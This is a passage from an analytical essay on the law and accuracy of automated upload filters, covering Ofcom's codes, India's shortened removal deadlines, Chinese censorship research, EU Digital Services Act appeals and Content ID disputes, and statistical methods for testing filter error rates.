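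The first code to affect the woman in the example came on 18 May 2026, when Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that certain services match uploads against hashes of intimate images, using a database at least as good as StopNCII's. A victim can add a hash to such a database before anybody posts the picture, so if the woman still has a copy, the network can block the man's first attempt on Monday morning, which no removal deadline can do. If he took the picture and she never had it, she can't make the hash, and the filter can stop only later copies. In its announcement, Ofcom said it expected the measure to take effect in autumn 2026. It also runs an enforcement programme on intimate images and said in May that it would act against services without proactive protections (*Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*).

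Ofcom's next decisions were narrower than its June 2025 proposals, which included automated tools to detect fraud, illegal suicide content and grooming. Its *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommends software to detect previously unidentified child abuse images, and hash matching for terrorist material. It also extends hash matching for known child abuse images to more services, including pornography sites that carry users' uploads. The grooming measures Ofcom adopted concern which accounts strangers may contact and how a service identifies children's accounts. Ofcom will consult on a wider range of harms in spring 2027.

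Ofcom has so far not called for automated screening for most of the offences that worried the barristers. No code calls for a classifier to detect racial hatred or sympathy with migrants. But the statutory duty still covers those offences, and a cautious company may filter for them anyway. Matching uploads against hashes of terrorist content again raises the problem of the news report that contains twenty seconds of propaganda.

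Searching for previously unidentified child abuse images may lead the police to a child who is still in danger. But it is the riskiest of the new measures for innocent users, because such images are so rare that most of a classifier's flags may be wrong. On a pornography site, the classifier also has to distinguish a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old, which people often can't do from a photograph. Ofcom also recommends that services ban users who share child abuse material, so an uncorrected mistake can get a user banned as well as block a picture.

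Parliament has 40 days to object to the November codes, and they take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they can't apply before mid-January 2027. Ofcom has a separate power to order a service to use accredited technology, but it can't exercise that power until ministers approve accuracy standards.

### India's three-hour rule

In India, a platform keeps its safe harbour only if it follows the government's Information Technology Rules of 2021. Amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 tightened these rules for AI-generated content and shortened the time platforms have to remove content.

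In India, a service with more than five million registered users must now ask people whether their upload is "synthetically generated" before displaying it. The term covers sound and pictures that a computer has created or altered so that they pass for a real person or event, but not routine editing. The service must use technical measures to check the answer, and label the material if it is synthetic. Companies that offer AI tools must also try to stop users from making unlawful material with them, such as forged documents or sexual images of people who haven't consented.

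This orders screening more explicitly than anything in the British Act, because the rule sets when the check must happen and covers all such uploads. The usual outcome is milder, since a synthetic video that breaks no law goes online with a label. A wrong label can still do damage. If a detector flags a real, shaky phone recording of police beating a protester as AI-generated, people can still watch it, but many will disregard it.

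The amendments also cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. For complaints about intimate images the limit fell from 24 hours to two, so the woman in the example could expect her picture to be removed on Monday, two days before the American deadline. The three-hour limit is harder to justify. The EU's one-hour rule applies to terrorist content, whereas the Indian notices can concern public order, decency, defamation or friendly relations with other states. Three hours is too short to ask the author for an explanation or get careful legal advice. A platform that misses the deadline can lose its safe harbour and be held liable for what its user wrote.

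The 2021 rules already required large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools against child abuse images, depictions of rape, and copies of material they had removed before. The main protection for users in the rules is that a large platform that removes a post on its own initiative has to notify the author, give reasons and allow a challenge. The author can then appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. This arrangement is reasonable for a dispute about spam, but weak for a post that embarrassed a minister, because the central government appoints the committee's members.

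Indian judges have disagreed about how much control officials may have over online posts. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a platform has to act only on a court order or a government notification, and need not judge users' complaints. In 2024, in a case brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra and others, the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have put platforms at legal risk if they left up posts about the government's business that an official unit had labelled false.

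In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court, by contrast, dismissed X's challenge to Sahyog, a portal through which officials send removal notices. X had argued that the portal let officials avoid the safeguards in India's formal procedure for blocking content. The court held, among other things, that X could not rely on a free-speech guarantee that the constitution reserves for citizens. X appealed. The shorter removal deadline makes X's argument about safeguards more important, because a post will usually be gone before anyone can question the notice.

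### China's political filters

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators that find prohibited information in users' posts to stop its transmission, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Some rules require review before publication. Regulations issued in 2017 required sites to check readers' comments on news before displaying them, and under a 2019 standard from the official online video association, short-video platforms were to review every video, title and comment before publication. The prohibited categories include obscenity and incitement to crime, as elsewhere, but also harm to the nation's honour and interests, and spreading rumours that disturb social order. Since January 2026, fines can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and the authorities can close a site or cancel its licence.

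King, Pan and Roberts (2014) tested this system in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, published in Science. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts that they and their assistants had written. They chose at random whether each post concerned an event with potential for collective action, such as a street protest, or some other event in the news, and whether it supported or criticised the government. They then recorded which posts appeared at once, which the sites held for review, and which disappeared later. Because the content was assigned at random, differences in how the sites treated the posts could be attributed to it.

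Sixty-six of the sites automatically held at least some posts. About 40% of the submissions went into review, and 63% of those never appeared. The automatic step seems to have relied on crude keyword matching, since it also caught posts that praised the government. Human censors sorted posts more carefully. Posts about collective action were much more likely to disappear, whichever side they took. Posts that criticised leaders and policies mostly survived if they were unlikely to lead to street gatherings.

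The three researchers also set up their own social media site in China to see what the software offered. Its options included holding posts by keyword or by user. The supplier's support staff advised them to employ two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The state sets the aim and the penalties, and each company chooses its tools and how cautious to be.

The posts date from 2013, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese censors tolerate now. They also covered only public sites. Citizen Lab reported in 2016 that WeChat, the country's main messaging app, dropped messages containing certain keywords without telling the sender or the recipient, which left users with no decision to appeal.

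Language models make screening much less crude because they can often detect what a keyword list can't, such as a complaint that uses only ordinary words or a proverb that hints at a ruler's fall. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, found on an unsecured server and built to train a model to flag sensitive material. Its top priorities included pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes, and it also covered political satire and Taiwan. The examples included complaints about police who extort money from business owners. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it acts before publication. If it is typical, recent tools flag grievances long before they turn into protests, which were the target in 2013.

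An outsider can in principle say whether a filter was wrong to block an image as child abuse, but no such test exists for a political category such as harm to the nation's honour, which means whatever the authorities currently take it to mean. A platform facing closure has strong reason to interpret the category broadly, and it has no court to tell it that it went too far. A more accurate filter makes matters worse here, because it suppresses more of what people want to say about their government.

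British and Chinese law both require a result, threaten large fines and let companies choose the software. A hash matcher works the same way whether its list holds abuse images or pictures of Tiananmen Square. Critics of every such law point out that a government that has made platforms install the matcher can later ask for a longer list. Of the other three countries, India comes closest to the Chinese pattern, because its officials can order platforms to remove political speech within three hours.

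American, British and Indian screening duties differ from China's in how openly people can contest them. Legislatures and regulators in the three countries publish what platforms must block or remove, and newspapers attack them for it. Ofcom consulted for months on its codes and dropped or postponed several proposals. The Bombay High Court struck down a rule that the Indian government wanted. Squires and Foubister could publish a 24-page argument that a Bill was unlawful while Parliament was still debating it, and a British user whose upload disappears can complain about it on another site. In China, other sites have the same duties, the state blocks most foreign ones, and censors are likely to target posts complaining about censorship.

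## Appeals against a blocked post

Suppose the woman who filmed the street protest lives in Belgium. When she uploads her clip, a classifier mistakes the shoving in the crowd for a riot, and the platform wrongly blocks the clip under its rule against violent content. She can complain to the platform, go to an out-of-court dispute body, complain to a regulator or sue. EU law lets her use these remedies in any order, but most people start with the platform, which can publish the clip immediately.

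### Notice and reasons

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to send the user whose post it blocks a "clear and specific" statement of reasons by the day the block takes effect. The statement must identify the rule and the facts the platform relied on, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision. This duty covers any restriction on the visibility of user content, which should include a block at upload.

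According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the duty doesn't apply if the platform has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (roughly, spam). If a filter mistakes a charity's fundraising message for a scam, the platform will probably rely on the spam exception, and the charity may never learn of the mistake.

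Many notices that do arrive are not very useful. Vargas Penagos cites Kaushal and colleagues' finding that platforms often give only generic facts, in brief texts that mostly look automatically generated. If the woman's notice gives only "violent content" as the reason, she can't tell whether the problem was the shoving, the sound or her caption.

Under the European Media Freedom Act, a very large platform that wants to restrict a recognised media service under its own terms and conditions must first send its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. Private users learn of a block only when it happens.

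### The complaint to the platform

Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a user whose post is blocked has at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely" way, but the DSA sets no deadline in days. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. The copyright directive gives uploaders a stronger right, to have a person decide. A platform could argue that it complies with Article 20 if an employee approves a language model's recommendations in batches.

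The reviewers are not independent. Vargas Penagos notes that they work for the company whose filter blocked the post, and that the DSA requires them to be diligent and non-arbitrary but does not require impartiality. The advantage of internal review is that the company can carry out its decision at once.

Users win many of these complaints. Kieran Maynard added up the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, at least in part, in 17.7 million (39.1%). Agence Europe reports European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions over two years and platforms overturned 30% of them. Neither set of figures separates blocks at upload from later removals. Article 20 also covers people who reported a post that the platform then left up, so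 some successful complaints led to a removal.

Reviewing complaints properly is affordable. At one minute each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 510 people working eight hours a day for six months. At ten minutes each, the platforms would need about 5,100 people between them. A large company can reasonably say that people can't check every upload, but it can't use that excuse for complaints.

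### Out-of-court dispute bodies

Article 21 lets the woman take her case to any certified dispute body that covers it, even if she hasn't complained to the platform. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, which cover different platforms, subjects and languages. She pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she acted in obvious bad faith. The body must decide within 90 days, or 180 if the dispute is highly complex.

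The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to accept its decision. Vargas Penagos recalls that the original DSA proposal would have made these decisions binding.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

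In 72% of these decisions, the platform did not send the disputed content, so Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default without reviewing it. These defaults do not show whether the platform was right, so the centre's headline rates need careful interpretation. The centre reported that more than three-quarters of its decisions in its first ten months went against the platform, but that figure included defaults. Counted the same way, the share for the year to March 2026 would be 88%, compared with 59% among the roughly 2,900 cases in which the centre saw the content.

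The rate for removed posts is lower still. The centre disagreed with the platform on 52% of the nearly 600 it reviewed. Only 20 of those posts concerned violence and crime, and the centre sided with the user on 12, so the woman can't learn much about her own chances from these figures.

Users who dispute account suspensions fare worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but got enough material to review fewer than 150 of them. Some platforms said they could not find the content, although the user had supplied the details that the centre and the platforms had agreed would identify it.

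YouTube sent nothing to the centre in its first ten months, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send material.

Platforms also vary in whether they act on decisions. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* gives figures from User Rights, a German body, for how often users got the result they wanted, either because the platform gave in early or because it carried out the decision. The rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. Different kinds of cases may explain some of this gap, but how much each company cooperates probably matters more.

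Appeals Centre Europe says it still gets no consistent information on compliance, although the DSA requires platforms to publish the share of decisions they implement. It made more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that platforms acted on. Those complaints asked platforms to remove hate speech, and platforms may be more willing to restore a post than to remove one. For example, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

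Industry and academic critics have doubts about the dispute settlement bodies. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complains in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the DSA doesn't define the expertise a body needs. Vargas Penagos reports a concern about the independence of Appeals Centre Europe, which received money from Meta's Oversight Board and has three of that board's trustees among its founding directors. However, the centre's results show no obvious favouritism towards Meta. It overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed, 49% of TikTok's and 47% of Instagram's.

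### The regulator and the court

The woman can also complain to Belgium's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA. If the complaint is about one of the large platforms, the Belgian authority would usually pass it to its counterpart in Ireland, where most of them have their European headquarters. A coordinator can fine a platform and order it to end a breach, and Vargas Penagos thinks such an order could include restoring a blocked post. But coordinators investigate breaches of the DSA, and one wrong decision about a protest clip isn't necessarily a breach, because the DSA requires platforms to be careful rather than right every time.

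A regulator is more useful when many people have the same problem. Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, told Courthouse News that his organisation can point to patterns, but regulators must decide when a pattern becomes a question of systemic compliance.

Finally, she can sue at any stage. A judgment binds the platform, and the DSA lets users claim compensation for harm caused by a breach. But few people would go to court over a two-minute video. Vargas Penagos cites research by Pietro Ortolani, who finds that high costs, long proceedings and uncertainty about which country's courts have jurisdiction make court inaccessible to many users.

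| Step | Time | Cost to the user | Who decides | Is the platform bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | By the day of the block | None | The platform, often by software | It is the platform's own decision |
| Complaint to the platform | "Timely", with no fixed deadline | None | The platform, with qualified staff supervising | Yes, by its own decision |
| Out-of-court body | 90 days, or 180 for complex disputes | None or a nominal fee | A certified independent body | No |
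| Regulator | No fixed deadline | None | The national coordinator | Yes, if it issues an order |
| Court | Often months or years | Court and lawyers' fees | A judge | Yes |

The complaint and out-of-court rules don't apply to small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff. A user of a small forum gets a statement of reasons and can then go only to the regulator or a court.

### Disputes over a song

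If Content ID blocked the clip because of the pop song in the background, the woman's dispute goes first to the rights holder who made the claim. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the rights holder has 30 days to respond, and the claim expires if they don't. A record label that ignores her can therefore keep the clip off YouTube for a month, unless she can use the fast-track appeal for blocked videos.

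If the label upholds its claim, she can appeal, and the label must then drop the claim or file a formal removal request. If she contests that too, YouTube puts the video back, and the label has to go to court to have it removed. To settle the dispute out of court, she can use ADR Center in Italy or ADR Point in Greece, since Appeals Centre Europe doesn't handle copyright disputes.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2.5 billion claims, or 0.51%. They won 67% of these disputes and 75% of the appeals that followed. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the rights holder had to sue or back down, and fewer than 1% of those, or about 100 at most, led to a lawsuit.

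In 2024, disputes over YouTube Content ID claims usually ended in the uploader's favour because the rights holder withdrew the claim or didn't answer in time, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. In *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report*, Plagiarism Today doubts that a result reached after a 30-day wait is really in the uploader's favour.

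Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that claims over AI imitations of a person's likeness do not include the option to share advertising income, which is what keeps most videos with a Content ID match online.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

A 39% success rate for users' complaints would mean that 39% of blocks are wrong only if the people who appeal were a random sample of those the platform blocked.

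Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Half of the 100 wrongly blocked users appeal, and so do 50 of the other 900. If the reviewers always get it right, they reverse 50 of the 100 blocks. Appeals succeed 50% of the time, although only 10% of the blocks were wrong. In general,

w = s / (s + (1 − s)·k)

where w is the share of blocks that are wrong, s is the share of appeals that succeed, and k is how many times as likely a wrongly blocked user is to appeal as a rightly blocked one. In the example, k is 9. The table applies the formula to two published success rates.

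| k | Complaints under the DSA (39.1% succeed) | Content ID disputes (67.4% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% wrong | 81% wrong |
| 1 | 39% | 67% |
| 5 | 11% | 29% |
| 20 | 3% | 9% |

Nobody has published a comparison of how often people appeal wrongful blocks and correct ones. People probably appeal wrongful blocks at a higher rate, because those who know they broke a rule have less reason to complain. But the reverse could be true for some kinds of content. A scammer can appeal every block automatically, while a nurse whose health video was wrongly blocked may worry about drawing more attention to her account.

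The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right and that a successful appeal means the platform was wrong, but either assumption can fail. Reviewers uphold some bad decisions, as with the picture of the Himba women on Instagram, and a user may win a dispute because a record label never answered it, even if the label had a good claim.

The dispute rate has the same weakness. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones. People may make worse claims than software, or they may be handling the doubtful cases that software leaves to them. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of claims, including undisputed ones.

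The dispute bodies' overturn rates come from an even more selective sample of cases, because these bodies hear only from users who go outside the platform and can usually review the content only if the platform sends it.

### What an appeal can't repair

People can't appeal against a block they don't know about. WeChat is an extreme example because it drops messages without telling the sender, and exceptions to the DSA's notice requirement leave similar gaps in Europe.

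An appeal can also take too long. The woman's clip is news on Tuesday, while people are arguing about what the police did. If the platform restores it nine weeks later, it still has some value to a historian or a court as a record of the protest, but it adds little to the argument. The ECtHR has called for particular speed in cases about news publications. EU law requires the largest platforms to handle media companies' complaints first, but does not extend this priority to a bystander with a phone.

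Many users give up after losing a dispute. Uploaders lost about 4.2 million Content ID disputes in 2025. Some then won on appeal, but the published figures don't show how many of the others had a valid case but gave up. Most of those who gave up thought the video was not worth more effort or feared a penalty if they lost again.

A person reviewing an appeal may also defer to the AI's score. If the reviewer sees the clip beside the words "violence, 0.93", has a minute to decide, and must write an explanation to overturn the block, confirming it is the easy choice. Such a review satisfies the DSA's ban on purely automated decisions, and it makes the filter look more accurate because fewer appeals succeed. Platforms could reduce the problem simply by hiding the score until the reviewer has decided.

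Even obvious mistakes can survive every stage of appeal. In October 2026, Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos, used an automated tool to claim musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube took down the video, which had 125,000 views, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that the company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter at 404 Media. Shokin's video was removed after publication, but people whose uploads are blocked rely on the same kind of appeal. They are also less likely to interest a reporter, because they have no audience to notice the loss.

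If the woman has lost her phone and the platform has deleted its copy by the time she wins, her post cannot be restored. The EU's terrorist content regulation makes platforms keep removed material for six months, or longer if a review is still under way. Vargas Penagos notes that the DSA has no such rule for out-of-court disputes, though its six-month period for complaints suggests that platforms should keep the content at least that long.

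The public also loses when a post is blocked, but the people who would have seen it can't appeal because they don't know it exists. A successful appeal gives the author a remedy, but it doesn't bring back the discussion that might have followed if the post had appeared on time.

### The Freedman safeguards online

The three safeguards from Freedman v. Maryland are a useful standard for comparison because the Supreme Court designed them for a system that stops speech in advance and makes mistakes. They don't bind private platforms or European governments.

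Maryland's censors had to prove that a film was unprotected. Under the DSA, the burden is mostly on the user. The platform must give reasons for its decision but doesn't have to prove anything unless the user acts, and it must reverse the decision only if the user's complaint contains "sufficient grounds". Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions put the burden on the platform, because a company that doesn't supply the content loses, but losing has little consequence when the decision isn't binding.

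Freedman v. Maryland required film censors to license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The DSA doesn't require platforms to do either. A block lasts until somebody reverses it, and the complaint procedure has no fixed deadline. The last stage of a Content ID dispute is much closer to the Freedman rule, because the video goes back up unless the rights holder sues. Few rights holders sue, which suggests that many would drop their claims if they always had to go to court. But an uploader reaches that stage only by contesting the claim repeatedly, and the video may have been offline for weeks by then.

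The last condition was a prompt final ruling from a judge. European users can go to court, but the DSA gives them no fast procedure. They can also go to a dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes 65 days on average, which is shorter than the six months that one Maryland case took, but the maximum of 180 days is about as long.

The system therefore fails all three tests as the Supreme Court wrote them. The ECtHR might still accept it under its more flexible standard if a quick and careful complaint procedure made up for the lack of automatic review by a judge.

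### How much a right of appeal is worth

No court could match the platforms' complaint systems. They reversed 17.7 million decisions in six months, free for the people who complained, and even a slow answer usually arrives before a first court hearing would. Vargas Penagos expects the out-of-court bodies to attract users because they are simple and cheap. If judges had to rule on every blocked post, governments would need to create special courts with fast procedures.

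Defenders of filters also point out that a mistaken block is usually easier to put right than a mistaken publication. A platform can publish a wrongly blocked protest clip a week later, but it can't recall a stolen nude photograph that strangers have already saved.

How far this argument goes depends on how many users actually get their posts back. Let q be the share of wrongly blocked users who appeal and win, and d the fraction of a post's value that is gone by then. Appeals repair

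q·(1 − d)

of the total harm from wrong blocks. If 5% of these users win and their posts have lost half their value, appeals repair 2.5% of the harm. If half of them win and the posts have lost only a tenth of their value, appeals repair 45%. A platform that justifies a strict filter by saying that users can appeal should be able to show that its own figures are closer to the second case.

The defence holds for stolen intimate pictures and known child abuse images even if hardly anyone appeals. It is much weaker for classifiers that detect violence or hate speech, because they make more mistakes and often block posts about current events.

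Appeals can also help people who never complain, if the platform corrects the cause of the wrongful block. After one successful appeal, it should remove a wrongly listed image from its matching bank. Meta failed to do this with the cartoon of the Colombian police officers.

### Keeping disputed posts online

Some rules reverse the usual order and keep a disputed post up during review. Germany's copyright act does this for short extracts and for uploads that users mark as legally permitted. The 24-hour right of reply for media companies is a milder version. Vargas Penagos suggests that when a filter blocks a post as equivalent to one that a court has condemned, the platform could tell the user about the supposed match and let them remove the content or contest the decision. X has a similar procedure. In some cases it requires users to remove a post before they can post again, unless they appeal,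 though it hides the post during the appeal.

The filter with 32% precision in the earlier example blocked 995,000 permitted posts and 475,000 forbidden ones out of 100 million uploads. Suppose users could publish a blocked post at once by objecting, pending a human check, and that half of the wrongly blocked users and 5% of the correctly blocked ones did so. About 497,500 permitted posts and 23,750 forbidden ones would appear, a ratio of 21 to 1. Reviewers would have about 521,000 posts to check, which would take about 8,700 hours at a minute each.

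Rule-breakers would soon learn to object, though. If all of them did, 475,000 forbidden posts would go online, almost one for each permitted post, and the filter would do little more than add a click. The platform would need a penalty for false objections that doesn't deter honest users from objecting. The DSA's penalty is mild. After a warning, platforms must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file obviously unfounded ones. This would have little effect on a spammer with a hundred accounts.

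The option therefore makes most sense for established accounts and for rules whose violation does limited harm in the hours before a review. It is unsuitable for intimate images, child abuse material and scams, which do most of their harm in those hours. The protest clip lies between these cases, since footage of a real riot could encourage others to join in. A platform that doesn't want to publish it on the woman's word alone could have a person review it on Monday night, before less urgent posts such as cooking videos.

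## Oversight of error-prone filters

Appeals correct mistakes one at a time, and only when somebody notices and complains. A regulator can go further by setting conditions that a filter must meet before it blocks anything, having outsiders check samples of its decisions, and making the company fix a fault for everyone it affected. European and British law include some of these measures, but neither sets a maximum error rate for upload filters.

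### Which rules suit a filter

Blocking an upload before publication makes most sense when a filter can detect the violation from the upload alone and when removal an hour later would be too late. Known child abuse images meet both conditions, as do copies of a fake bank login page. A defamatory claim usually meets neither, because a filter can't determine whether the claim is true, and a court can award damages afterwards.

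Ofcom's June 2025 proposals included tools against fraud, grooming and suicide content, which it has not adopted so far. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, an article from SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, objects that such tools have access only to the post and perhaps some other data on the platform, while for many offences guilt depends on facts found elsewhere.

The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and unbiased a kind of software is before recommending it in a code. Ofcom's June 2025 proposals left each service to decide whether a suitable tool existed and met the criteria. The service would have to test the tool on suitable data, strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, and have people review an appropriate proportion of what it detected. Ofcom proposed no minimum figure for precision or recall.

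Criteria this flexible can apply to both a small forum and Facebook, but they don't constrain either very much. Companies could block one lawful post for every fraudulent one, or ten, and call either balance appropriate.

### Ofcom's minimum standards of accuracy

Ofcom has the power to order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), including CSEA in private messages. This power depends on accuracy standards, which the government published on 4 September 2026 in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

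Under Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), the draft it sent ministers in May, assessors examine a tool's technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability, each of which has several objectives. They give each of the developer's answers five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one point if it has notable limitations, and otherwise none. A tool needs at least 80% of the available points for its performance metrics, 40% for every other objective, 60% in each of the four areas and 60% overall. The overall requirement is redundant, because a weighted average of four scores of at least 60% can't be below 60%.

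The developer must measure the tool's false-positive rate, but the draft sets no limit on it. The points depend on the quality of the evidence, so a tool that wrongly flags 2% of lawful pictures, with thorough evidence, could outscore one that wrongly flags 0.01% with poor evidence. The results must also show that the tool can detect the forbidden content and suits the setting it was designed for. An assessor can therefore reject a hopeless tool, but must use judgement to do so.

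Ofcom's published sample questions for the audit are more demanding. To earn full marks on the first, a developer needs independent verification of its results and a breakdown of false positives by type of content and language. But that is one of five sample questions on performance metrics. If the real audit had five questions of equal weight, a tool could score nothing on that one and still reach 80%. Ofcom says the questions are only illustrative, so the final version may close this gap.

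MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom, which had considered testing every tool itself, rejected mandatory independent testing. The National Crime Agency had asked for test data with an explicit ratio of illegal to innocent material. Ofcom declined to fix a ratio or name a dataset, partly because it could not easily tell whether a developer had run the test honestly. That difficulty is a good reason not to trust a developer's own test, but it also supports the independent testing that Ofcom rejected.

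The ratio of forbidden to permitted material in a test set strongly affects some measures of accuracy. The filter with 32% precision in the earlier example would have 99% precision on a test set that is half forbidden material. Its false-positive rate is 1% in both cases, so Ofcom was right to make that rate the mandatory measure.

Ofcom's main defence is that accreditation is only the first stage. Before ordering a service to use a tool, it must consider whether the order is necessary and proportionate, taking into account freedom of expression and privacy. It would look at the false-positive rate again, and might commission tests of how well the tool works on the service. Reassessing the tool is sensible because its errors depend on what people post on the service, but this leaves users' protection to a later decision with no fixed limit. Ofcom also concedes that suitable technology may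 not yet exist.

### How large a test must be

A regulator that wanted a numerical limit could derive one from the precision it is willing to accept. Rearranging the precision formula gives the highest tolerable false-positive rate:

f = b·r·(1 − P) / (P·(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, r is the share of forbidden posts that the filter catches, and P is the lowest acceptable precision. If 0.5% of posts are forbidden, the filter catches 95% of them and nine in ten blocks must be correct, f is 0.053%. If only 0.05% of posts are forbidden, f is 0.0053%, or about one permitted post in 19,000.

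Proving that a filter is this accurate takes a large sample. Suppose a tester runs a filter on 3,000 random lawful posts and it blocks none of them. If the true false-positive rate were f, the chance of this result would be

(1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when f is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. But on 100 million lawful posts, a rate just under 0.1% still produces almost 100,000 wrong blocks.

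If a filter wrongly blocks none of n lawful posts in a test, the result supports an upper limit of about 3/n on its rate of wrong blocks. A test would therefore need about 300,000 lawful posts, with none wrongly blocked, to show that the filter would wrongly block fewer than 1,000 in 100 million.

A company can test a new filter on a large number of posts with little human review. It can run the filter on live uploads without letting it block anything, and have people check only the posts it would have blocked. If the filter would block 0.5% of 300,000 uploads, reviewers have 1,500 posts to check, which takes 25 hours at a minute each. Live uploads also give more realistic results than an old collection of labelled examples.

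A random sample can still miss a serious fault. Suppose one lawful post in 200 is a report about a war, and a filter wrongly blocks a tenth of these reports but no other lawful posts. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.05%, and it has a 22% chance of making no mistakes on 3,000 random lawful posts. A test on 30 lawful war reports would reveal the fault 96% of the time. A good test therefore combines a large random sample with smaller ones on subjects where mistakes are likely, such as war, sexual health and satire.

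Testing a filter requires separate samples for each language, labeled by people who speak it. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent, biased and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak them. If the test uses the same poor labels, the filter can score well by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

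### Checking a filter while it runs

Test results go out of date as slang, news and spammers' methods change. Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish, at least once a year, indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must do so every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The article doesn't define an error, so one company can count successful complaints while another counts disagreements between software and reviewers.

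Random samples give a more reliable error rate, provided that the team running the filter doesn't choose them. If independent reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen blocks, they can usually estimate precision (the share of blocks that were correct) to within about three percentage points. Checking 1,000 blocks for each major language and rule would show where mistakes are most common.

Estimating what a filter misses takes far more work. The filter with 32% precision missed 25,000 forbidden posts out of 100 million uploads, or about one in every 3,900 posts it let through. Reviewers would have to read roughly 390,000 published posts to find 100 misses. If they also mistook 1% of lawful posts for violations, they would wrongly report about 3,900 more. Platforms can reduce both problems by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold, adjusting the result for the uneven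 sampling, and having a second person confirm each apparent miss.

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can demand data and access to premises, and its opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month from receiving the recommendations to report what it will do about them or justify doing something else. An auditor is disqualified if it did other work for the platform on the same subjects in the previous year, has audited it for more than ten years in a row, or accepts a fee that depends on the result.

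These rules limit the conflict of interest, though the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. A bigger weakness is that auditors check compliance with the DSA, which doesn't specify how accurate a filter must be. An auditor can object that a company calculated its error rate badly, but has no legal threshold to compare the rate with.

Since October 2025, Article 40 has also let researchers studying risks such as illegal content or harm to fundamental rights apply to a national regulator for data that the largest platforms don't publish. This is especially useful for studying upload filters, because outsiders can collect public posts but not posts that never appeared. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it will probably argue that data about filter thresholds would do both.

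Filters that match files against a list also need a check on who can add files to it. Ofcom's code on child abuse images expects a list's supplier to verify material before adding it, review disputed entries, remove mistakes and protect the list from tampering. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation reported multiple false positives in outside databases, including GIFCT's, and asked for a transparent process with effective oversight. Ofcom replied that it would consider such errors before ordering a service to use a tool, and an order could specify the database.

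A stricter rule would require two organisations to confirm each entry before any filter could use it to block uploads. The list's supplier would also record who added the entry and why, and suspend the entry if nobody still held the original file. Because confirmation would delay blocking in the hours after an attack, emergency entries could take effect immediately and lapse after a few days unless a second organisation confirmed them. GIFCT currently falls well short of this, since its members rarely comment on each other's hashes.

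### Limits of human review

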